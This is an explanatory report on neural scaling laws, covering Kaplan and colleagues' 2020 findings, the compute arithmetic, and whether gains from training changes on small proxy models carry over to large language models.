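# Scaling laws as grounds for predicting a training change's effect on large models from small ones

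## Why do researchers test changes to training on small models?

A full-size training run of a large language model costs too much to repeat, so engineers try out most changes on small models and expect the results to hold at full size. The reason they give for expecting this is often a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error to its size, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted the best-known scaling laws to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

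### Training a language model

A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the models of Kaplan and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and the rest to other continuations, such as "a" or "located". It computes these probabilities from its parameters, which are numerical weights. A large model has billions of parameters.

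Training begins with random parameters. The training program feeds the network a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and calculates which direction to change each parameter to make those tokens more probable. It then moves every parameter slightly in that direction and takes the next batch. The optimizer is the rule that turns those directions into steps. Kaplan and colleagues' standard set-up used 250,000 steps, each on about half a million tokens.

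This stage is called pretraining, and nearly all the classic work on scaling laws is about it. Chatbots then go through further stages, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks.

The yardstick for pretraining is the loss: the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, where lower is better. For each token in the text, one takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and records $-\ln p$. The loss is the average over all $T$ tokens:

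$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The loss is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if it gives a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.61. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8. Some authors prefer perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information. A loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

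The text has to be unseen because a network can memorize its training data, so Kaplan and colleagues kept back 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. Developers still do much the same. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyse these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss should become a common metric for comparing developers. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers care more about performance on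 real tasks than about loss itself, but it is harder to determine how closely the two are related.

Three quantities describe the scale of a run. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and C the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. They hang together in a simple way. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

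$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens thus takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current large model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. It has 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Using only the active parameters, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 28,000 times as many as for the smaller model.

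Besides the scale, a developer has to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step, the batch size sets how much text goes into a step, and weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. Bad choices can ruin an otherwise sound run.

### What a power law looks like

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly with N, D and C, in each case along a power law. A power law has the form

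$$L = aX^{-\alpha}$$

where $X$ is the measure of scale, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the exponent, which sets how fast loss falls as scale grows.

In an invented example with an exponent of 0.1, the loss is 4.00 at some starting amount of compute. It falls to 3.18 with ten times the compute, 2.52 with a hundred times, and 2.00 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 21 per cent, so each absolute reduction is smaller than the one before, yet takes ten times as much additional compute.

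On ordinary axes, this power law is a curve that drops steeply at the left edge and then runs almost flat, so loss seems to barely change among the large models. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, the same numbers form a straight line, because taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log L = \log a - \alpha \log X$, the equation of a line with slope $-\alpha$. Much of the appeal of scaling laws is that a straight line is easy to extend. Researchers can fit the line to a few small models and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

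Under a pure power law, loss would approach zero as scale increases. Real text is never fully predictable, so many fits add a constant, called the irreducible loss, that the predicted loss never falls below. Reflection AI fitted a curve of this kind to its small models. Such a curve is a straight line on log-log axes only after researchers subtract the constant, which they have to estimate.

### Recipes, interventions and proxies

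Suppose a team has always trained its models with Adam, the standard optimizer, and one of its members devises a new one. The team is about to train a large model and can afford only one full-size run, so it has to decide whether to switch without comparing the two optimizers at that size.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat questions like this as problems of cause and effect, and their vocabulary is useful. The training recipe is everything the developer chooses about a run: architecture, data, optimizer, settings and schedule. A training intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the recipe, here the swap of optimizers. Its effect is the difference between the results with the change and the results without it. In symbols, for a recipe $\psi$, a change $a$ and an outcome $y$ such as the loss,

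$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

where $\emptyset$ stands for leaving the recipe alone. The $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average, because two runs of one recipe with different random seeds end at slightly different losses.

The team can afford to train the large model only once, which gives it one of the formula's two terms. If it spends its whole budget on a run with the new optimizer and gets a good loss, it still does not know whether Adam would have done better.

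So the team trains small models in pairs that differ only in the optimizer, with one model using Adam and the other using the new optimizer. Small, cheap models that a developer trains to learn what would happen to a larger one are called proxy models, and the larger one is called the target model. If the new optimizer reaches a lower loss in pair after pair, the team uses it to train the target model.

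*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that data teams at frontier companies regularly train small proxy models to choose the data for full-scale runs. Researchers often choose architectures and hyperparameters the same way, according to *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025).

Reflection AI used a careful version of this procedure. Every change to the pretraining recipe, whether to the model, the data mixture or the numerical precision, had to be tested on a "ladder" of models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters before it could be used in the 23-billion target model. Within each test, every model had the same number of training tokens per active parameter. The engineers fitted a curve to the losses of the unchanged recipe and used it to estimate how much compute that recipe would have needed to match the changed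 one. They accepted the change if it reliably saved compute across the ladder without making training less stable or lowering benchmark results. They treated compute differences of less than 5 per cent as noise, and found that models below half a billion active parameters gave little signal.

A developer may want to carry over settings or a conclusion, such as "the new optimizer beats Adam", from a small model to a large one. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a developer who cannot afford a full search on a large model, finds the best hyperparameters for a small one, and hopes to deduce the large model's from them. A naive conversion isn't guaranteed to work, and the best learning rate, for example, usually falls as models grow. The conclusion could still hold for a larger model even if every setting behind it has to change. The team in the example needs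 the conclusion to hold, but it also needs workable settings to get any benefit.

### What small runs cost

The saving from small models is larger than their size suggests. Developers usually give a larger model more data. If D grows in step with N, so that $D = kN$ for some fixed number $k$ of tokens per parameter, then

$$C \approx 6N \times kN = 6kN^2$$

and compute grows with the square of model size. A model half as large costs a quarter as much to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work out what a single run at 1 billion parameters would buy at smaller sizes:

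| Parameters in the small model | Size relative to the large one | Small runs for the price of one large run |
|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 1/8 | 64 |
| 34 million | 1/32 | 1,024 |
| 4 million | 1/256 | 65,536 |

The fractions are exact because the model sizes are powers of two, and the "1 billion" model has about 1.07 billion parameters. If the data had stayed fixed while the model shrank, the 134-million-parameter run would have used an eighth of the large run's compute instead of a sixty-fourth.

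At these prices, a team planning one run at 1 billion parameters could spend a tenth of that run's budget on about a hundred models at 34 million parameters, enough for fifty pairs. It could then repeat the comparison with different random seeds and learning rates. Lourie and colleagues used 1,535 runs at three sizes to compare two versions of the standard architecture. By the same arithmetic, those runs cost as much as between four and five runs at 1 billion parameters. The smallest of their models trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor, whereas Beam occupied 6,144 processors for almost four weeks.

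As small models get closer in size to the target, a team can train fewer of them with the same compute. On a ladder like Beam's, which holds tokens per parameter constant, training compute grows with the square of the number of active parameters. The full run therefore uses as much compute as about 6,000 runs at 300 million active parameters, but only about 15 at 6 billion.

Experimentation can be expensive overall even when each run is cheap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6 and 12.3 per cent over slightly later periods. The remainder includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and the training of unreleased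 models, so it does not measure small-scale testing alone. The estimates also have wide error bars. Still, most of the R&D compute spending at all three companies went on work other than the final runs, and a good part of that work was deciding what the final runs should be.

### The inference from small to large

All this spending on small models makes sense only if their results are informative about the large one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) describes how scaling laws are meant to provide this link by predicting a target model's loss from models that are easier to train, which gives developers an efficient way to compare optimizers, datasets and architectures. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) calls the laws useful for "derisking expensive training runs".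 The inference is that because loss follows a smooth law across scale, a gain seen in small models will appear in large ones.

For the team with the new optimizer, the first half of that sentence is about Adam's line on a logarithmic plot, and the second half is about the distance between that line and the new optimizer's. König and colleagues point out that people who say "there is a scaling law" are usually claiming that small-scale results carry over, and that no number of experiments on proxy models can establish this without further runs at larger scale. Lourie and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about small models, concede that six years of work on scaling laws has not yet fully led to the cheap experiments people expected, and they attribute much of the shortfall to poor tuning. The rest of this report examines whether the inference holds, and for which kinds of change.

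## What did Kaplan et al. measure in 2020?

Kaplan and colleagues published their paper on 23 January 2020. Nearly all of it is about how the loss changed when they ran one training recipe at many sizes. A small part compares a few different recipes, and those comparisons matter most to anyone who wants to test a training intervention on a small model.

### One recipe at many sizes

The main models were all Transformers, the architecture behind almost every current language model. A Transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, and the length of the list is the model's width. In the standard design, the layers together have about

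$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

parameters. This count leaves out the embeddings, the table that gives each token in the vocabulary its starting list of numbers. In a large model the omission hardly matters. But one of the small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table. Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single line.

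The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, counted this way. The training text was WebText2, which contains 20.3 million web documents gathered from Reddit links that had earned at least three "karma" points. To study the effect of dataset size, the team trained models on subsets of WebText2 ranging from about 22 million to nearly 23 billion tokens.

Most other training settings were the same for all model sizes. A standard run covered 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the full dataset. The learning rate rose for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Models above 1 billion parameters took too much memory to train with Adam, so the team switched to Adafactor, which needs less memory. The paper does not compare the two optimizers at equal size.

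### The three power laws

Each of the basic laws describes what happens when one quantity is scarce and the others are plentiful:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C_{\min}) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C_{\min}}\right)^{0.050}$$

The team measured the law in N by training models of many sizes on the whole dataset until the models had almost stopped improving. They measured the law in D by training a single model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of different sizes, stopping each run when the test loss no longer fell.

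To find the compute law, Kaplan and colleagues looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget. All the runs shared one batch size, so many used more compute than necessary. To correct for this, they estimated how much compute each run would have used with a very small batch, and called this quantity $C_{\min}$. They expressed it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The correction changed the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. They recommended the corrected law for predictions, so the best-known compute exponent depends partly on estimated compute.

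To see what such an exponent means, take a model with 1 billion parameters. The law in N gives it a loss of $88{,}000^{0.076}$, or 2.38 nats. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} = 0.95$, which brings it to 2.25. The factor is the same at every size, so going from 1 million to 2 million parameters also cuts the loss by 5 per cent. The other two laws work the same way:

| Quantity | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on loss | Increase needed to halve the loss |
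|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.076 | × 0.95 | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens, D | 0.095 | × 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, $C_{\min}$ | 0.050 | × 0.97 | about 1 million times |

The formulas have no term for irreducible loss. Kaplan et al. knew that loss could not fall to zero, but they saw no bend in the lines within the range they tested.

Months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, and seven smaller versions, which they described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The trend in loss with compute that Kaplan et al. had found continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. This is strong evidence that one can predict a large model's loss from small ones, but only for one training recipe, because Brown and colleagues did not train a second series with part of the recipe changed.

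The exponents also depend on the kind of data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on images, video and mathematics problems. Loss again followed power laws, this time with a constant added for the irreducible loss. The exponent for model size was 0.24 on 8-by-8-pixel images, 0.13 on 32-by-32-pixel images and 0.16 on mathematics, compared with 0.070 for language. Kaplan et al. had trained on only one dataset, so they could not have measured how much the exponent varies with the data.

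### Varying two quantities at once

Real projects run short of several things together, so Kaplan and colleagues also fitted two joint laws. The first covers model size and data:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Inside the brackets, the N term represents the effect of limited model size and the D term the effect of limited data. The larger term dominates. With unlimited data, the D term vanishes and the formula reduces to a law for N alone. Likewise, an unlimited model leaves a law for D alone. The fitted values were $\alpha_N = 0.076$, $\alpha_D = 0.103$, $N_c = 6.4\times10^{13}$ and $D_c = 1.8\times10^{13}$, close to those of the separate laws.

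Suppose a developer increases a model's size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Kaplan et al.'s formula predicts that the loss will fall from 2.77 to 2.37 with 22 billion training tokens, but only from 3.28 to 3.22 with 220 million. The drop is about seven times larger with the larger dataset, so a developer who tested the change only on the smaller one would conclude that it was hardly worth making. The formula therefore implies that a change's effect can depend heavily on the scale of the test. Kaplan et al.'s remedy was to increase data along with model size, using roughly five times the data for eight times the parameters.

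The formula is less well supported than the single-variable laws. Kaplan et al. chose it partly on the principle that overfitting should shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is large, which they called speculative. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the formula to runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then used it to predict runs with other ratios. On average, it accounted for half the variation in loss, while a rival formula from 2022 accounted for 78 per cent.

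The second joint law replaces the amount of data with the number of training steps, S:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{6.5\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{2{,}100}{S_{\min}}\right)^{0.76}$$

The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if training continued indefinitely with plenty of data. The second is the additional loss that further training can still remove. The second term uses $S_{\min}$, the number of steps the run would have needed to reach the same loss with a very large batch, so that runs with different batch sizes can be compared. By this formula, a model is 0.31 nats above its eventual loss after 10,000 such steps, and 0.05 nats above it after 100,000.

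N does not appear in the second term, so models with 1 million and 1 billion parameters approach their final losses along curves of the same shape, with the larger model's curve lower. This suggested that short runs could be almost as useful as small models, since one could train for a while and extend the curve. However, the fit used only Adam runs, and the second term describes how quickly the optimizer makes progress, which is what a new optimizer is meant to change.

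The same law also implies how to allocate compute. Most of any increase should go to a larger model, with model size N growing as $C_{\min}^{0.73}$. Ten times the compute calls for about five times the parameters and twice the data, and each run should stop while its loss is still about 10 per cent above the level it would reach at convergence. Brown and colleagues followed this advice when they trained GPT-3 on just 300 billion tokens. Work on the Chinchilla model in 2022 showed that this allocation was wrong, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the error to leaving embedding parameters out of the count and to the small size of the models.

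### The shape of the network

The same number of parameters can make a deep, narrow network or a shallow, wide one. To compare these shapes, Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed while changing the number of layers, the number of attention heads (parallel units within each layer that draw on earlier tokens) or the size of the feed-forward network that makes up the rest of each layer. Loss varied by only a few per cent. The aspect ratio, which is width divided by number of layers, could change 40-fold with little effect on loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only networks with a single layer or an extreme shape clearly departed from the trend.

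This finding did the most to make the details of a recipe look unimportant. Kaplan et al. likened their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without depending on most properties of its molecules. Brown and colleagues relied on the finding for GPT-3. They chose each model's width and number of layers to spread the work evenly across their processors, citing the 2020 result that loss was not very sensitive to such choices.

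The finding is rather odd support for testing interventions on small models, though, because it shows that changes to a model's shape have small effects. If shape never matters much, developers can learn little about it from a proxy model. The finding also gives them little basis for predicting whether the larger effect of some other change would persist at larger scale.

Whether a difference counts as small also depends on whether it is measured in loss or in resources, because the exponents are so low that a modest difference in loss corresponds to a big difference in parameters or compute. Under the paper's laws, a model with a 3 per cent higher loss would need almost 50 per cent more parameters, or about 80 per cent more compute, to make up the difference. By comparison, Reflection AI's engineers took compute savings of more than 5 per cent seriously when they tested changes for Beam.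 Under the 2020 compute law, a 5 per cent saving corresponds to a reduction in loss of about a quarter of 1 per cent. The shape experiments were precise enough to show that size matters far more than shape, but a team choosing between two recipes needs to detect much smaller differences.

Later tests of shape seem to contradict one another:

- *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two models with 1.01 billion parameters and equal compute, and finds that 36 layers consistently beat 9.
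- Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, found that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The law in N would put only about 0.01 nats of that down to the difference in size.

The two results may be compatible. If both teams used roughly standard layers, the formula for N gives aspect ratios of about 40 and 340 for the first pair, and about 45 and 130 for the second. Henighan and colleagues put the best ratio for language at around 100, and in each pair the model closer to that figure did better. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) likewise derives a best aspect ratio from separate laws for width and depth, and concludes that loss changes so little near it that precise tuning is unnecessary.

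A gap of 0.12 nats is still larger than one would expect from a flat optimum. Tuning may explain some of it, since according to *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026), earlier work showed that deep models can become more efficient when their set-up and optimization are adjusted for depth. The best shape also depends on the data. Henighan and colleagues found that an aspect ratio of about 10 was best for images, video and mathematics. So even this finding, perhaps the most reassuring in the 2020 paper, holds only within a range of shapes and for one kind of data.

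### LSTMs and recurrent Transformers

The paper also compares the Transformer with the LSTM, the standard network for text before it. An LSTM reads tokens one at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory of what came before. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs of several sizes on the same dataset, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss at different positions in the context. LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the beginning, but they did worse on later tokens, where a good prediction can depend on something hundreds of words back.

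The comparison offers some evidence that small experiments can settle a question of architecture, because the Transformer's advantage appeared in models of modest size, well before anyone had built a very large one. But the advantage depended on the length of the text, so a proxy experiment can mislead if its contexts are too short, even if its models are large enough. If the team had tested only on contexts of a few dozen tokens, they might well have concluded that the two architectures were equally good. They had reason to be wary of short contexts, because even modest Transformers trained on 8 tokens at a time beat their largest 1,024-token models on the very earliest tokens.

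They also tried recurrent Transformers, which reuse their parameters by passing the text through the same layers repeatedly. These did slightly better than ordinary Transformers at equal N but slightly worse at equal compute, because reusing a parameter takes as much compute as using a new one. Which architecture is better therefore depends on whether the developer holds N or compute fixed, and scaling up would not remove this ambiguity.

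Those were the only alternative architectures in the study, and two comparisons are a small basis for generalizing. The paper also does not report how the gap between LSTMs and Transformers would change beyond the sizes tested.

### Other kinds of text

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether improvements on one kind of text carried over to others. They took the models they had trained on WebText2 and measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a huge general scrape of the web. Loss was higher on the unfamiliar text, but it fell with model size at almost the same rate, so the gap widened only very slowly. For a given WebText2 loss, loss on the other text was the same whether the model was early in a long run or at the end of a short one. The number of layers also made no difference to how well models of about 1.5 billion parameters did on the other text.

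If models rank in the same order on every text, a team can compare its small models on a single test set without worrying much about which one it uses.

This experiment varied the text used for testing, but all the models had trained on WebText2. A team choosing between two training sets needs to know whether the set that produces the better small model will also produce the better large one, and the parallel curves provide no evidence about that.

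The curves did not stay parallel for every later model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters, and plots its loss on several kinds of text alongside the losses of smaller versions. For the models between 417 million and 7.1 billion parameters, the points lie close to a straight line. Gopher's loss still fits that line on PG-19, a collection of old books, but is far from it on many other sets, most of all on a set of news summaries. The paper leaves open whether Gopher had trained on too little data or the trend itself bends at that size. A developer who had checked only the old books would have missed the problem.

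### Learning rates and chance

Kaplan and colleagues tested many learning rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters. The choice was mostly irrelevant, they concluded, provided that the rate rose gradually at the start, fell almost to zero at the end and was high enough in total. It would be easy to take this as permission not to tune small models very carefully. But larger models needed lower rates to keep training from diverging, and for most runs the team used a rule of thumb:

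$$\text{learning rate} \approx 0.003239 - 0.0001395 \ln N$$

The rule gives a learning rate of 0.0013 for 1 million parameters and 0.00035 for 1 billion. It works well across the range of model sizes it was derived from but fails soon above that range. Above roughly 12 billion parameters, it gives a negative learning rate, which makes no sense. Kaplan et al. warned that the rule breaks down beyond 10 billion.

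In the same tests, repeated runs of the small model varied by about 0.05 nats by chance, so the authors advised averaging several runs before trusting any smaller difference. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the variation between random seeds at about 0.02.) The spread seemed to be about the same on larger models. At a loss of 2.4 nats, adding roughly 30 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by 0.05. Comparing a single pair of runs could therefore miss a very useful intervention. Chance variation affects a fitted law less because the law draws on many runs, which may be why the curves were so smooth although individual runs varied.

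Kaplan et al. also cautioned that they might have failed to tune a hyperparameter that affects scaling, such as momentum or the size of the initial random parameters. They suspected that short runs could use higher learning rates than long ones, but had not tested this. Because proxy runs are usually short, this omission matters more for people who use the laws to justify small experiments than it did for the laws themselves.

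### Where the authors expected the laws to fail

The fits were poor for the smallest dataset, which had about 20 million tokens. The model went through it in 40 steps and began to overfit very early. Kaplan et al. thought that training on so little text might be a different regime. They also had not varied their methods of preventing overfitting, and acknowledged that better ones could change the results.

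The laws also fail at large scale, where two of them contradict each other. In compute-efficient training, the amount of data less than doubles for every tenfold increase in compute. The law in D gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with that data, and this limit falls roughly as $C_{\min}^{-0.03}$. The compute law predicts that loss falls faster, as $C_{\min}^{-0.050}$. On logarithmic axes these are straight lines with different slopes, so they must cross, and beyond the crossing the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allows.

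Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and said the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. That was far off in 2020. By the usual formula, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days and Beam about 38,000. Current models are trained with amounts of compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected at least one of their laws to have broken down.

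Kaplan et al. conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which Transformers had learned all the reliable information in text. Henighan and colleagues later suggested that larger models learn more from each token, until a single pass over the data captures nearly everything they can learn from it and only more data helps. The blog post *the scaling inconsistency* compares the model to a machine working a quarry, where a better machine extracts the stone faster but cannot extract more than the quarry holds. On this account, the compute law was steep because small models learn inefficiently, and it has to flatten as efficiency improves. An intervention that helps a model learn more from each token could then help small models a lot and large ones much less, though neither source tested one.

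Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and wrote that without one it was difficult to know in what circumstances the laws "can be trusted". There are now some candidate theories. In Liu's, described in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, one part of the loss comes from crowding many features into a limited width and falls in inverse proportion to width, while another part shrinks as more layers average out one another's errors. *Neural Scaling Universality* combines these effects to predict that the part of the loss due to model size falls with an exponent of one third. This is hard to compare directly with the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020, because theirs describes the whole loss.

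Kaplan et al. measured only loss, and their last warning was that a smooth fall in loss could conceal abrupt changes in what models can do, just as steady growth in a whole economy doesn't show which new technologies are behind it. Brown et al. soon found something similar on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. When they rewrote the questions as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put a few solved examples in front, the accuracy of their smallest model fell by almost 20 per cent, while that of GPT-3 rose by 10 per cent.

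## What does a scaling law imply about the effect of a change?

A developer may want to use a series of small models to predict three things about a large one: the loss it will reach if only the scale changes, which of two recipes will give the lower loss at that size, and how much lower that loss will be. A single scaling law, like those in the 2020 paper, supports only the first prediction, because it describes only one recipe.

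The team choosing between Adam and a new optimizer needs only the ranking if switching adds no training time or engineering work. If the new optimizer slows down every step or takes months of engineering, the team also needs to know the size of the gain.

### Forecasting the loss of one recipe

Scaling laws have their best record on this task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs. König and colleagues recount that in 2024 DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxy models that used 1,000 times less compute. More recently, Reflection AI found that Beam's loss on held-out code and web text matched the prediction from a series of smaller models.

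These forecasts concern the end of training. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, forecast the whole loss curve. They rely on a regularity called scaling collapse. Take several models of different sizes, all with the same number of training tokens per parameter, and plot each one's loss against the fraction $x$ of its run that it has completed. Then subtract a constant $L_0$ from every loss and divide each curve by its own final value. The curves now lie almost on top of one another, along a single curve $\Phi(x)$ that falls to 1 at the end of training. An ordinary scaling law predicts where the large model's curve will end, and $\Phi$ supplies its shape:

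$$L(x) = (1-\Phi(x))\,L_0 + \Phi(x)\left(E + aC^{-\alpha}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss and $C$ is the compute of the full run. The fit also excludes a short period at the start of training, when the curves are less regular.

Bu and colleagues used models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to predict the loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent throughout. They then extrapolated by a factor of about 130 in compute to predict the loss curve of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Microsoft had already trained. This test was made less demanding by taking the law for the final loss from Microsoft and fitting the shape of the curve to the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints. The prediction came within 0.3 per cent of the final loss and was off by 0.34 per cent on average over the other 92 checkpoints.

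To get such results, a developer has to keep the training recipe consistent across model sizes. Bu and colleagues prescribe the same optimizer, tokens per parameter and shape of learning rate schedule at every size. They recommend scaling down the learning rate and weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, and keeping the aspect ratio fixed. The models also have to be large enough, for example at least 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

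Within those limits, the method worked for two optimizers, several architectures and a public collection of small models covering 25 training datasets. This is good evidence that many recipes follow regular laws, though the laws may differ between recipes. König and colleagues note that in DeepSeek's work the coefficients changed with the composition of the training data, so a developer who changes the data cannot simply reuse the old fit.

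### Converting a lower loss into compute

To predict the effect of a change, one needs a law for each recipe. Call the old recipe A and the new one B:

$$L_A(C) = E_A + a_A C^{-\alpha_A} \qquad L_B(C) = E_B + a_B C^{-\alpha_B}$$

In each law, $a$ sets the height of the curve above the irreducible loss $E$.

The difference between the two losses is awkward to interpret, because a reduction of 0.02 nats that a small model achieves with little extra compute may cost a large model a great deal. Developers therefore convert it into a compute-equivalent gain: how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. One reads the old recipe's law backwards to find the compute at which it reaches the new recipe's loss, then divides by the compute that the new recipe used:

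$$G(C) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L_B(C)-E_A}{a_A}\right)^{-1/\alpha_A}$$

Reflection AI used this formula to judge changes for Beam. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model, uses the same measure and calls it "efficiency gain". A gain of 1.3 means that the old recipe would need 30 per cent more compute to match the new one.

The formula's constants all come from the old recipe's scaling law. The developer fits that law once, to the ladder of runs without the change, and can then convert the loss of any new run into a gain. This one law is enough to measure the gain at the scale tested, but predicting the gain at another scale also requires the new recipe's law, or an assumption about it.

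Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, likewise treat the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. They fix the old recipe's compute and measure how much less the new recipe needs. The two conventions agree if the gain is constant. If the gain changes with scale, they attach the same gain to different amounts of compute, so comparing published figures requires knowing which convention each figure is based on.

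A change's gain also depends on which training resource is measured. Microsoft AI compared two ways of arranging a model's experts (sub-networks, only a few of which process each token). For the same models and losses, the alternative had a gain of 1.03 relative to the company's own design when the engineers counted arithmetic operations, but 0.82 when they counted training time on their hardware, which reversed the ranking.

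### When the gain is constant

Suppose that the two laws have the same irreducible loss and the same exponent $\alpha$. Substituting $L_B$ into the formula for the gain gives

$$G = \left(\frac{a_A}{a_B}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The gain doesn't depend on compute. On a logarithmic plot of loss above the irreducible level, the curves are parallel lines with the same horizontal distance between them everywhere, so a gain of 1.3 in a small model will also be 1.3 in a large one. People who trust small experiments usually assume something close to this.

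If there is no irreducible loss and the compute exponent $\alpha$ is 0.050, the 2020 value, then $1/\alpha$ is 20. Lowering the loss by 1 per cent is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by $0.99^{-20}$, or about 1.22, and lowering it by 2 per cent is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.50.

The same multiplication applies to noise. At a loss of 3 nats, the variation of 0.02 between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues estimated corresponds to a change of about 14 per cent in compute, and the variation of 0.05 in their learning rate tests corresponds to about 40 per cent.

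With an irreducible loss, a constant gain looks different. Microsoft's law for the series that includes its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, as Bu and colleagues quote it, is

$$L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{-0.177}$$

A change to that recipe with a constant gain of 1.22 would lower the loss by 1.3 per cent at 10²² operations but by only 0.5 per cent at 10²⁵, because less removable loss is left at the larger scale. Someone who plotted only the loss might conclude that the change was becoming less effective, even though it still saved the same proportion of compute.

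Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefits of new architectures and datasets often diminish as compute grows. Its engineers therefore calculate the gain at several compute budgets to distinguish a gain that is really shrinking from one that only looks smaller when measured in nats.

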